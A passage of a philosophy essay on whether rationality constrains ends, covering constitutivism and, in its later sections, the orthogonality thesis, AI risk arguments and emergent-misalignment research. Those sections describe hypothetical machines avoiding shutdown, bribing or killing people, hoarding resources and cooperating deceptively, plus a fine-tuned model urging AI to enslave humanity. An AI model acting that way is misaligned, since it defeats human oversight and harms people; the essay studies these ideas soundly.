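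Jollimore also compares moral reasons with scientific evidence. Someone could doubt that the sciences provide compelling evidence without abandoning logic. Most of us would call her unreasonable, but Jollimore thinks it a stretch to call her irrational, and he suggests we might say the same of someone who rejects moral reasons. If a kind of reason weren't genuine because someone could doubt it in this way, scientific evidence wouldn't provide genuine reasons either. So Osric's ability to ignore moral reasons while reasoning well about everything else doesn't settle whether he has such reasons.

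Peter Railton uses the tortoise to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thinks her question shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality, because she is asking whether complying would serve her ends. He adds that she can't treat this commitment as just another end she could give up, since the regress would then begin. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that she could think of it as a capacity she has and still ask why she should use it. Brunero (2005) also disagrees with Railton and Dreier, arguing that the regress shows only that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combining the pursuit of an end with taking the necessary means.

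Believers in objective value can face the tortoise's regress too. Suppose they tell Osric it is a fact that he ought not to invade. He can ask why he should act on that fact. If they reply that it is also a fact that he ought to act on the first one, he can ask the same question again. Korsgaard uses a regress of this kind to argue that norms can't simply be facts that we discover and then apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the realist has already answered the question, because a normative fact just is one that requires people to act in some way. If that is correct, and it is a fact that Osric ought not to invade, then he makes the tortoise's mistake when he keeps asking why he should obey it. But he can still ask, without making that mistake, what grounds there are for thinking it is a fact.

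## Attempts to derive ends from agency itself

Osric, the king who wants above all to conquer his neighbours, can keep asking what grounds there are for thinking he ought not to. Constitutivists answer that he supplies the grounds himself whenever he acts, because accepting certain norms or ends is part of being an agent. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes the strategy as explaining the authority and content of the norms that apply to a thing by its nature. In the usual illustration, a chess player needs no separate argument for trying to avoid checkmate, since someone who doesn't care about being checkmated isn't really playing.

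The attempt to derive ends from agency itself is the most serious challenge to the view that rationality leaves ends open. Constitutivists hope to argue only from what Osric already accepts by acting, whereas Rawls had to add a value that Osric rejects. If they succeed, rationality requires more of people's ends than the four axioms do, so the first premise of the relabelling argument is false.

### Korsgaard's argument from the means-end norm

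Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power, so far as reason decisively influences him. He thought this followed from what willing is and needed no special discussion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a puzzle. If willing the end simply included willing the means, Finlay would be right that nobody can violate the means-end norm.

Korsgaard's solution is that willing an end requires committing yourself to taking the means, but not living up to that commitment. Suppose Jonas decides to write a novel and knows that he will finish it only if he writes every morning. His decision commits him to writing every morning. If he stays in bed, he has still made the decision, but he is failing by a standard he set for himself.

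In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard argues that this norm cannot stand alone. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People can fail to take the means to their ends, so a person's end can't be simply whatever she wants most at the moment.
2. Willing an end must therefore be more than wanting it. It is committing oneself to bring the end about, and to take the means it requires.
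3. A person can commit herself in this way only if she takes the end to be good in some sense and thinks there is a reason to pursue it.
4. If there were no norms for ends, nothing could make that thought correct, and her commitment would have no authority over her.
5. So there is a requirement to take the means to our ends only if there are also norms for ends.

Suppose that on Monday Jonas wants most of all to write his novel, and on Tuesday he wants most of all to sleep. If his end is always what he wants most, then on Tuesday his end is sleep, and staying in bed is an excellent means to it. We can criticise him only if the novel is still his end on Tuesday. Korsgaard thinks it is still his end because he committed himself to it as something worth doing.

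This is a good objection to anyone who equates a person's ends with her strongest present desires. But an instrumentalist can say that the novel is still Jonas's end because he still *intends* to write it, whatever he thinks of its value. The means-end requirement applies to intentions, which last longer than moods.

Some philosophers, including David Velleman, explain that requirement by norms for belief. On one version of their account, if Jonas intends to write the novel, he believes that he will write it. He also believes that he will write it only if he intends to get up early. He should then believe that he intends to get up early, and if he has no such intention, something is wrong with his beliefs. This explanation doesn't mention any norms for ends, but it may not cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but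 doesn't believe she will, because she knows she tends to ride on autopilot. She would still be incoherent if she refused to intend what she knew to be necessary for stopping. Even so, Korsgaard would have to rule out all such explanations to show that the means-end norm needs norms for ends. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the opposite view, that instrumental reason needs no such support.

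### Ends pursued against one's judgement, and single lapses

R. Jay Wallace objects to the third step because he thinks people can pursue ends against their own judgement, without seeing anything good in them. A man who has sworn off gambling might now intend to place a bet even though he sees nothing good in doing so. If he knows that the betting shop closes at six, and at half past five he still hasn't formed an intention to set out, he is as incoherent as Jonas, even though he never thought the bet was worth making.

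Korsgaard could reply that the gambler must see *something* good in betting, such as the thrill, or he wouldn't choose to bet. This may be true, but it makes the third step very easy to satisfy. If a thrill that the gambler despises satisfies it, Osric's love of conquest does so even more easily.

Kant's own examples raise a related difficulty. He says that a doctor needs certain means to cure a patient and a poisoner needs certain means to kill a victim, and either can fail to intend those means. Some interpreters think Kant held that nobody can really will an immoral end, which would derive morality from agency very directly. But the poisoner would then have no end in the relevant sense, so we couldn't explain why it is incoherent for him to plan a murder and not buy the poison.

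Korsgaard also argues that people who constantly fail to take the means to their ends stop being agents. If Jonas always let timidity, idleness or depression stop him, he would never really will anything. His strongest desire at any moment would determine what he did, and his will would be no different from that desire. He must therefore conform to the means-end norm to exist as an agent.

This argument gives Jonas a reason not to fail all the time, but he wants to know why he should get up *today*. He can sleep through one Tuesday and be just as much an agent on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this objection to Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver. It would also apply to a similar argument for morality. Even if someone who never respected other people would eventually cease to be an agent, Osric could invade one small country without coming close to that point.

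### Having a standard and having a moral one

Even if all these objections fail and every agent has to judge her ends by some standard, it doesn't follow that there is one standard that every agent has to use. Similarly, a speaker has to use some language but doesn't have to use any particular one.

Osric has a standard. He thinks conquest is the noblest thing a king can do, and despises himself when he wastes a summer hunting. He can commit himself to a campaign, persist when he is tired, and regard giving up as a failure. So he meets every condition in Korsgaard's five steps.

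*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that there must be *required* ends, which is a stronger claim. But it also considers a kind of heroic existentialist, who thinks his end needs no authority beyond his own decision. If the means-end norm can bind such a person, then the norm for ends can require no more than standing by what you have decided. That would be enough to refute someone who thinks practical reason contains only means-end reasoning, but it wouldn't give Osric any reason to decide differently.

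In other works, Korsgaard tries to show that agency also requires the moral law. On her view, as Leffler (2019) explains in *New Shmagency Worries*, a person acts only if she unifies herself by acting on principles that she can will universally. Without such principles, she is a mere heap of impulses. Since Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act on such principles, Korsgaard concludes that every agent is committed to it.

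A person plausibly needs some general principles to be unified as a person. Osric's principle is to attack whenever he is likely to win. He applies it every spring, so his conduct is more than a series of moods. But this principle covers only his own campaigns. Kant wants him to ask whether everyone could act on it, and it isn't clear why his unity as a person depends on the answer. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects on Kant's behalf that Korsgaard confuses instrumental reasoning with moral reasoning by giving the norms of both the same source.

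Korsgaard has another argument, which *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* calls the regress argument. It is supposed to show that acting commits us to Kant's principle that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. If Jonas thinks his novel is worth writing and asks what makes it so, the argument goes, he finds that it matters because he chose it. This makes sense only if he also values his capacity to choose, which is what Kant meant by humanity. Since other people have this capacity too, Jonas must value it in them.

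The last two steps are doubtful. Voters can make someone mayor without being mayors themselves, so a person might give a novel value by choosing it and still not have to think that choosers are valuable. And even if Osric has to value his own capacity to choose, he may value it because it is *his*. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so if Osric's capacity gives him reasons, it gives them to everyone, and the same is true of a villager's. But a reason can be public in the sense that anyone can understand it. Osric understands why the villagers want to keep their grain, and he relies on this when he plans a siege, but he doesn't share their reason.

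### Gewirth's argument from purposive action

Alan Gewirth tried to reach moral rights in *Reason and Morality* (1978) without a theory of how agents unify themselves. He starts from the bare fact that people act for purposes, and argues that an agent contradicts himself if he denies other people's rights. Osric is supposed to reason as follows:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good, at least good enough to act for.
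2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, and other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choices, and "well-being" to mean the general conditions of successful action, such as life, health and enough to eat. If the argument works, Osric contradicts himself when he starves villagers to win a war. Osric has to accept each step of the argument from his own point of view. Gewirth doesn't claim at the start that freedom is objectively valuable or that anyone really has rights, so he avoids assuming a value Osric rejects.

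Osric can't easily reject the first two lines. Even a conqueror who doesn't mind dying in battle needs to be alive and free until the battle. The last line also follows from the one before it, because if being an agent is enough to give Osric a right, it is enough to give every agent one.

Most of the dispute concerns the move from "I must have these" to "I have a right to them". In line 3, "must" describes what Osric needs for his purposes, whereas line 4 says what *other people* ought to do. Gewirth argues that Osric can't accept line 3 and reject line 4. If he denied that others ought to leave him free, he would admit that they may take his freedom away, which would contradict his claim that he must have it.

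But there seems to be no contradiction. A chess player may need his queen to win, and do everything he can to protect it, without believing that his opponent has a duty not to take it. Osric can think of his freedom in the same way. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams objected that an agent doesn't have to lay down rules for other people. Osric can refrain from telling his neighbours that they ought not to imprison him without giving them permission to do it.

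Gewirth's defenders, the most thorough of whom is Deryck Beyleveld, say that the right in line 4 is not yet a moral one. Osric is claiming only that, from the standpoint of his own purposes, others ought to leave him alone. That claim is easier to derive from line 3. But if we extend it to everyone, it follows only that each of his neighbours can say the same from the standpoint of *her* purposes. Osric can agree that their grounds are as good as his. It doesn't follow that, from the standpoint of his own purposes, he ought to leave them alone. To conclude that, Gewirth needs a right that binds people whose purposes it doesn't serve, and Osric's need for freedom doesn't show that he has such a right.

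### Velleman's aim and Smith's desires

Velleman looks for an aim that all actions share. He compares action with belief, which many philosophers think aims at truth. A person who discovers that one of her beliefs is false doesn't need a further reason to regard it as defective. Velleman thinks actions similarly aim at self-understanding, so people tend to do what makes sense to them given what they know about themselves. In one of his examples, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly forgets what he is doing there and stops until he remembers.

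This gives people a standard for choosing, but which choices meet it depends on what they are like. Someone who knows that she is shy and loves birds will find it easier to make sense of spending an afternoon in a bird hide than at a party. Osric, who knows that he loves conquest, will find an invasion intelligible, and would be puzzled if he found himself sparing a neighbour he could easily defeat.

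Velleman claims only an indirect link between this aim and morality. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he argues that people find it easier to understand themselves when they also understand one another, and that this favours shared and broadly moral ways of life without guaranteeing them. This may well be true of people who live together as equals, but people in a court full of warriors might find a life of war the most intelligible.

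Michael Smith's much more substantive proposal starts from the idea that "agent", like "knife", names a kind of thing that can be better or worse at what it does. An agent finds out about the world and satisfies her desires in it, so an ideal agent does both perfectly. Smith thinks a person's reasons depend on what her ideal counterpart would want, and he argues that all ideal counterparts would share certain desires.

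The two capacities can conflict. A shopkeeper who wants to believe that her business is thriving, whether or not it is, might be able to satisfy this desire only by refusing to look at her accounts. Her capacity to satisfy her desires would then interfere with her capacity to form beliefs. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would want not to interfere with her own ability to form beliefs. She also depends on having both capacities in the future, so she would want to preserve them. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for her to care only about her own capacities, so every ideal agent would also want to help other people have them and not to interfere with their use. If this is right, Osric has reasons not to kill people, deceive them or let them starve.

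The disputed step is again the move from oneself to others. Osric relies on his future self to finish the campaigns he begins, but he doesn't rely on the villagers in that way. Calling the difference between himself and them arbitrary is like Parfit's claim, about the man who ignores future Tuesdays, that a day of the week can't matter. Most people would agree with both judgements, but consistency doesn't establish either. Smith needs to show that caring about other agents is part of being good *at agency*, as sharpness is part of being a good knife. But a ruthless strategist seems very good at finding things out and getting what he wants.

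### The shmagency objection

David Enoch argued in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that constitutivism would fail even if one of these derivations worked. If agency does have an aim that rules out conquest, Osric can still ask why he should be an agent. If "agent" means someone who has that aim, he would rather be a "shmagent", who does everything that agents do except share the aim. Enoch imagines a sceptic who tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like."

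The rules of chess bind people who are playing chess, but someone who prefers a slightly different game, which we might call shmess, can ignore them unless she has a reason to play chess. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch says the norms of agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we find ourselves with. They matter if we have an independent reason to be agents, but constitutivism was supposed to explain our reasons without assuming one.

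The best-known reply is that people cannot step outside agency as they can step outside chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two reasons. Agency has the widest "jurisdiction" of any activity, because someone who plays chess, gives it up or takes up shmess is always acting as an agent. It is also closed under reflection, which means that a person who asks whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency. Even someone considering suicide is looking for reasons and working out what to do about them. The shmagent who demands a reason is therefore already exercising the agency he claims not to care about.

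Ferrero offers this only as a partial defence. He doesn't try to derive moral norms from agency, and his argument relies on a very general idea of agency as the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to ask for and give reasons. Osric has this capacity, since he holds councils, hears objections and changes his plans. Even if he can't escape agency in this sense, it is still an open question whether it requires anything he rejects.

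Enoch also replies that "you inescapably do this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you actually do this" does. If human beings couldn't help being jealous, for example, it wouldn't follow that they ought to be. He also points out that the sceptic needn't be an actual person with a position to defend. A man who asks in English whether anyone has a good reason to speak English may look silly, but his choice of language doesn't answer his question.

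Leffler thinks neither reply defeats Ferrero, who uses inescapability only to show that there is no position outside agency from which to ask the question. Constitutivists can explain the authority of agency's norms in some other way, and an agent can still ask from the inside whether to remain an agent. This is fair to Ferrero, but it means the constitutivist must still give Osric the explanation he asked for.

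Evan Tiffany accepts that people can't opt out of agency in a minimal sense, but objects that constitutivists shift to a much richer kind of agency when they want to derive strong norms. Leffler thinks this objection begs the question, because constitutivists believe that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it has the rich features. Still, it seems reasonable for Tiffany to ask for an argument. Ferrero has shown at most that everyone who deliberates is an agent in the minimal sense. To use his reply, Korsgaard has to show that everyone who deliberates is also committed to the moral law, and Osric seems to deliberate without that commitment.

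### Martians, ideal advisers and good-enough ones

Leffler then makes a similar point with imaginary Martians, who are intelligent and well informed, and whose behaviour comes from ordinary beliefs and desires. Principles that everyone could follow play no part in their psychology, so on Korsgaard's theory they are not agents and never really act. Yet when a Martian decides what to do, it considers facts, such as that something would be painful, weighs them, and reaches a conclusion, so it certainly seems to have reasons. Because it has never been an agent in Korsgaard's sense, it can ask whether to become one without contradicting itself.

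Matthew Silverstein argued that this question makes no sense, since only agents can act and so only agents can have reasons for action. That is hard to maintain about a creature that deliberates as carefully as we do. A constitutivist might say that Martians have reasons of a different kind, or that it doesn't matter what they have, because humans can't become Martians. Leffler replies that we can imagine Martians as similar to us as we like, and that a theory of reasons ought to explain theirs too. This is convincing if Martians' reasons are the same kind of thing as ours. A determined Kantian will deny that they are, but then she has to say what Martians lack other than the moral law itself.

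Some constitutivists therefore stop claiming that agency is inescapable. As Leffler describes it, Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) proposes that features of agency can explain a person's reasons even if that person need not have those features. Similarly, in Smith's theory, Osric's reasons depend on what an ideal version of him would want, so he can't avoid them by declaring himself a shmagent, even if he is a very imperfect agent or hardly an agent at all.

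The difficulty then is to say why the *ideal* version should decide the matter. A perfectly sharp knife is the best kind, but someone who wants a slice of bread needs only one that is sharp enough. Leffler asks why a person shouldn't likewise take advice from a version of himself that is good enough. He imagines an adviser who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences form a cycle, so the adviser isn't perfectly coherent. But he prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all three, so the cycle doesn't affect what he recommends for dinner as long as spaghetti Bolognese is available.

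Smith answers that we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating well, as ideal agents do. Leffler replies that good but less than ideal deliberation might work just as well. This matters to Osric because, if only a perfect agent is certain to care about everyone's capacities, an adviser who falls slightly short might share his love of conquest and give him excellent advice about how to conquer.

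Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, applies the same objections to attempts to explain the means-end norm itself by what constitutes agency. If a creature could be very like an agent without being committed to taking the means to its ends, constitutivism wouldn't explain why the norm applies to it. So an instrumentalist who thinks constitutivism fails to explain moral norms can't assume that it explains the means-end norm.

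His position may still be stronger than Korsgaard's. A Martian could build ships, raise children and run a court without knowing anything of the categorical imperative, but it would hardly count as having ends if it never took the means to any. But this shows only that a creature with ends must *tend* to take the means to them, which it might do reliably without ever regarding it as a requirement.

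## The orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals

Leffler's Martians deliberate carefully without being committed to any moral law. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a machine could likewise be far better than any human at working out how to achieve things without coming to have better goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence. The name refers to axes on a graph that meet at right angles, so that a point can move along one without moving along the other.

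Bostrom imagines machines with a single final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks people find such machines hard to take seriously because all the intelligent beings they have met are human. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

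### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it more broadly. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side, since someone who didn't care about it could still be brilliant at planning. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some ends are irrational.

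The relabelling proof doesn't establish the thesis either, because a set of preferences can be consistent even if no mind could hold it and act on it.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was, for example, could do little to pursue it. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

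### Why it does not need Hume

Suppose a machine wants paperclips and could get more steel by dismantling a hospital. One might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that this was wrong, and that the realisation would stop it. On the Humean theory of motivation, a belief can't move anyone without a desire, so the objection fails. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if that theory is false, for three reasons:

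- The machine's desire for paperclips might be so strong that it overrides whatever motivation the moral belief provides.
- The machine might never acquire the belief. It could be excellent at means-end reasoning and still lack some faculty that a full understanding of morality requires.
- The machine might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, and yet it might still steer events towards a goal.

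The first reason assumes that the machine would still want paperclips after reflecting on that desire. A Kantian who thinks reasoning can create a new concern may also think it can remove an existing one. The third reason depends on whether anyone could build such a system. The second assumes less, because it requires only that someone can be good at planning without being good at ethics. An opponent would have to show that this is impossible.

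### Armstrong's arguments

Armstrong begins with agents that could exist only in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition works for any reward signal, so we could reward it for making paperclips or for feeding people without changing anything else.

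Armstrong extends the argument to agents that could exist in the real world by imagining that we ask this ideal agent to design a smaller one with the same goal. Anyone who denies that an efficient agent with some goal G could exist has to say that the ideal agent would fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail, even if it had a million years, huge resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy it unless it succeeded.

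This argument shows how much she commits herself to by denying the thesis, but it isn't an independent proof. If no efficient physical agent could have goal G, of course every designer would fail to make one. The argument is persuasive because it is hard to think of anything about paperclips that would make so much effort fail.

Armstrong then considers what people could build. People have had an enormous range of final goals, and he thinks that if we can build a machine as intelligent as a person, we can probably give it any goal that some person has had. People have an even wider range of instrumental goals. A man with a gun to his head may put great effort into opening doors or filling in forms, and the gun doesn't make him any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the roles of gunman and victim in one program, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and punishes the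 rest when progress stops.

His best argument about superhuman machines concerns an "Oracle", a system that accurately predicts the results of different actions. Suppose an Oracle predicts that one plan will produce 1,000 paperclips and 10 meals, and another will produce 10 paperclips and 1,000 meals. A simple program that picks the plan with the most paperclips will choose the first. If we change the program to count meals, it will choose the second. The Oracle's predictions are just as good in both cases, so the combined system is equally capable whichever goal we give it.

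The argument is weakest in assuming a ready-made list of plans. In the real world an agent has to come up with its own options, and if it can't tell which possibilities are worth considering, it won't know what to ask the Oracle. Perhaps an agent needs values to make that judgment, as the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued. But the values that help it find good plans for making paperclips need not include any concern for people.

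### Possible, easy to build and likely

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three different claims:

1. Highly intelligent minds with almost any final goal are *possible*.
2. Such minds are all *equally easy to build*, whatever their goals.
3. Among the systems that people actually train, ability and goals are *uncorrelated*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. Some combinations may still be harder to produce than others, and therefore rare among the agents that actually exist.

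Bostrom defends only the first claim. He says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we like, even if we knew how to build one. He rejects the second claim, since he thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. Armstrong also separates what can exist from what we could build. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines we could build, but don't prove it.

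The third claim is statistical, and neither Bostrom nor Armstrong establishes it. Armstrong mentions that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. This suggests that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but a few famous examples can't show that the two are uncorrelated, even in people. For machines, a correlation would depend on how engineers train them. If every laboratory trained its most capable systems to be kind, ability and kindness would be correlated, though a capable but unkind system would still be possible.

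The first claim matters most for whether reason settles our ultimate goals, while the other two matter more when deciding whether to trust a particular machine.

### Whether the argument for danger uses two kinds of intelligence

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that one kind of intelligence can serve any goal, but they doubt that this is the kind that would make a machine dangerous. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's goals, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which doesn't. If so, the two premises can't be combined, and the argument is invalid.

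Müller and Cannon give the example of a machine whose goal is to win at Go. It might reason that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It might also reason that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think that a generally intelligent machine could have this last kind of thought, but that the orthogonality thesis rules it out.

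Several readers replied that the thesis does not rule this out. A machine can consider the claim that winning at Go is unimportant, and even agree with it, without being motivated to act on it. Leonard Dung gives the same answer in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. A machine that wanted only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since giving up the goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

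Reading both premises as claims about instrumental intelligence answers the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine can see that a bribe or a disabled off switch would help it achieve its goals without rethinking those goals. Müller and Cannon think that instrumental intelligence isn't enough to threaten human existence. But to show this, they would have to identify a dangerous ability that a machine couldn't have unless it also let its moral reflections guide it.

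They have a better point about people, who regularly reflect on their final goals and do change them. Why should a clever machine be different? Dung first replies that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't convincing, because Kate's love of surgery and Lena's attachment to her painting were final ends in the ordinary sense, and neither was a biological drive. His second reply is that many AI systems have their goals fixed in training by a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of people. That is more plausible, but it depends on how engineers train the machines.

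Reflection also need not lead everyone to the same goals. One of Müller and Cannon's readers imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more and more intelligent. Each may drop some confused opinions, but each came to love his country because he was born there, not because of a bad argument that greater intelligence would expose. An opponent of the thesis has to explain why both would eventually stop being nationalists.

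### Whether a great reasoner would follow the moral truth

Some moral realists think they can explain this. Dung discusses an argument from Olle Häggström, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Those truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
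4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

These premises are fairly common among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer may accept both, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, as Dung notes.

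Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither. Others think the motivation can be outweighed. Either view would block the conclusion, but Dung grants the strong version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow.

A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is making a moral judgement when she says "I ought to help", perhaps because she is using "ought" only to report what other people would call right. They would also have to say that a machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong if it said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism therefore doesn't rule out a machine that behaves this way.

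A realist could answer that the machine would then be missing a truth, and that a real superintelligence wouldn't miss any. But this makes moral understanding part of the definition of "superintelligence". By that definition, the machine that turns people into paperclips isn't superintelligent, though it plans just as well. Bostrom's thesis is about planning, so the new definition doesn't affect it. The realist needs to show that an agent that misses moral truths would also plan badly.

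Peter Railton has offered some evidence of a connection between intelligence and goals. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a machine that learned about the world in the normal way might also learn a good deal about ethics. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with the possibility claim. It counts against the claim that ability and goals are uncorrelated only if sensitivity to ethical features brings some concern about them. Dung thinks Railton has shown at most a link between intelligence and moral *reasoning*.

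Constitutivists might expect any agent to be committed to moral rules. Armstrong mentions a writer who uses Gewirth's argument to conclude that machines would respect the freedom and well-being of others. Even if Gewirth's disputed step from needs to rights were sound, the argument would show only that a machine that ignored other people's rights was contradicting itself. People often contradict themselves and can still do difficult things, such as building bridges. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain.

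### Intelligence that evolved with its values

A more recent objection starts from biology. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. When an animal tastes a bitter berry and spits it out, the taste is both an unpleasant experience and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Its eyes pick out dangers and opportunities rather than recording everything equally. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

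Heylighen also thinks that any intelligent agent needs values to determine what is relevant. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life has far more possibilities, so an agent that tried to examine every course of action before choosing the one that would produce the most paperclips would never finish. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

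This is a good objection to a machine that considers everything, but Bostrom's machine only has to find better plans than its rivals do. A businessman who cares only about money may become very rich without first considering everything, including earthquakes, termites and sunspots.

Heylighen's argument also doesn't show *which* values an agent needs. Chess programs handle the huge number of possible games by estimating which positions are promising, so they need something like values. But in suicide chess, where players try to lose their pieces, a good program needs almost the opposite estimates. (Stuart Russell uses the two games to make a similar point about goals.) Neither program needs to care about people. Heylighen could reply that ordinary life, unlike the closed world of chess, requires a much richer set of values. But Osric attends to weak walls and hungry garrisons, and he acts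 very effectively in the real world.

Heylighen makes a more specific claim about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He argues that because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. If someone asks one for an efficient paperclip factory, he says, it won't suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. This may often be true, but it depends on what people wrote and how engineers trained the model, so it doesn't show what different training would produce. Heylighen himself says that models need guardrails against harmful requests and that users can sometimes get round them.

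### What trained systems are like

Unlike the possibility claim, the claim about correlation depends on experiments with today's systems. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to do well on many different reward functions, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward determines the goal, as Dung suggests, skill and goals vary independently in these systems. He leaves open whether engineers could train a system with a wide range of real-world abilities on any reward at all.

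The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more coherent preferences, and their preferences were more similar to one another.

The correlation doesn't show that intelligence leads to good values. The models learned from much the same text, which could explain why they ended up alike. Some of their preferences were also disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, according to the utilities fitted to its answers.

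In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20% of the time, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a class.

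This makes it hard to believe that a capable language model must keep the decent values it learned from human writing. But it also suggests that a model's dispositions don't vary independently, since training it to write bad code changed its answers on many other subjects. It might therefore be difficult to give a model one particular goal and leave everything else unchanged. Both experiments also measure models' answers to questions, and it is uncertain how far those answers reveal anything that counts as a final goal.

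### Common means to different goals

Bostrom thinks we can often predict some of a very intelligent agent's instrumental goals, even if its intelligence doesn't reveal its final goals, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Armstrong notes that the list resembles Rawls's primary goods.

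A machine may seek survival and resources as means to its goal, even if it places no value on them in themselves. For example, a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand may avoid being turned off, because it can't count sand once it is off. Even a modest goal could lead a machine to use a lot of resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It might have miscounted, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

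Convergence on means therefore guarantees nothing about ends. Bostrom warns that a machine might cooperate with people only while this served its goal, as Osric does with foreign ambassadors.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) considers how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Tarsney represents our ignorance by supposing that the agent's utility function is chosen at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other, so relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities.

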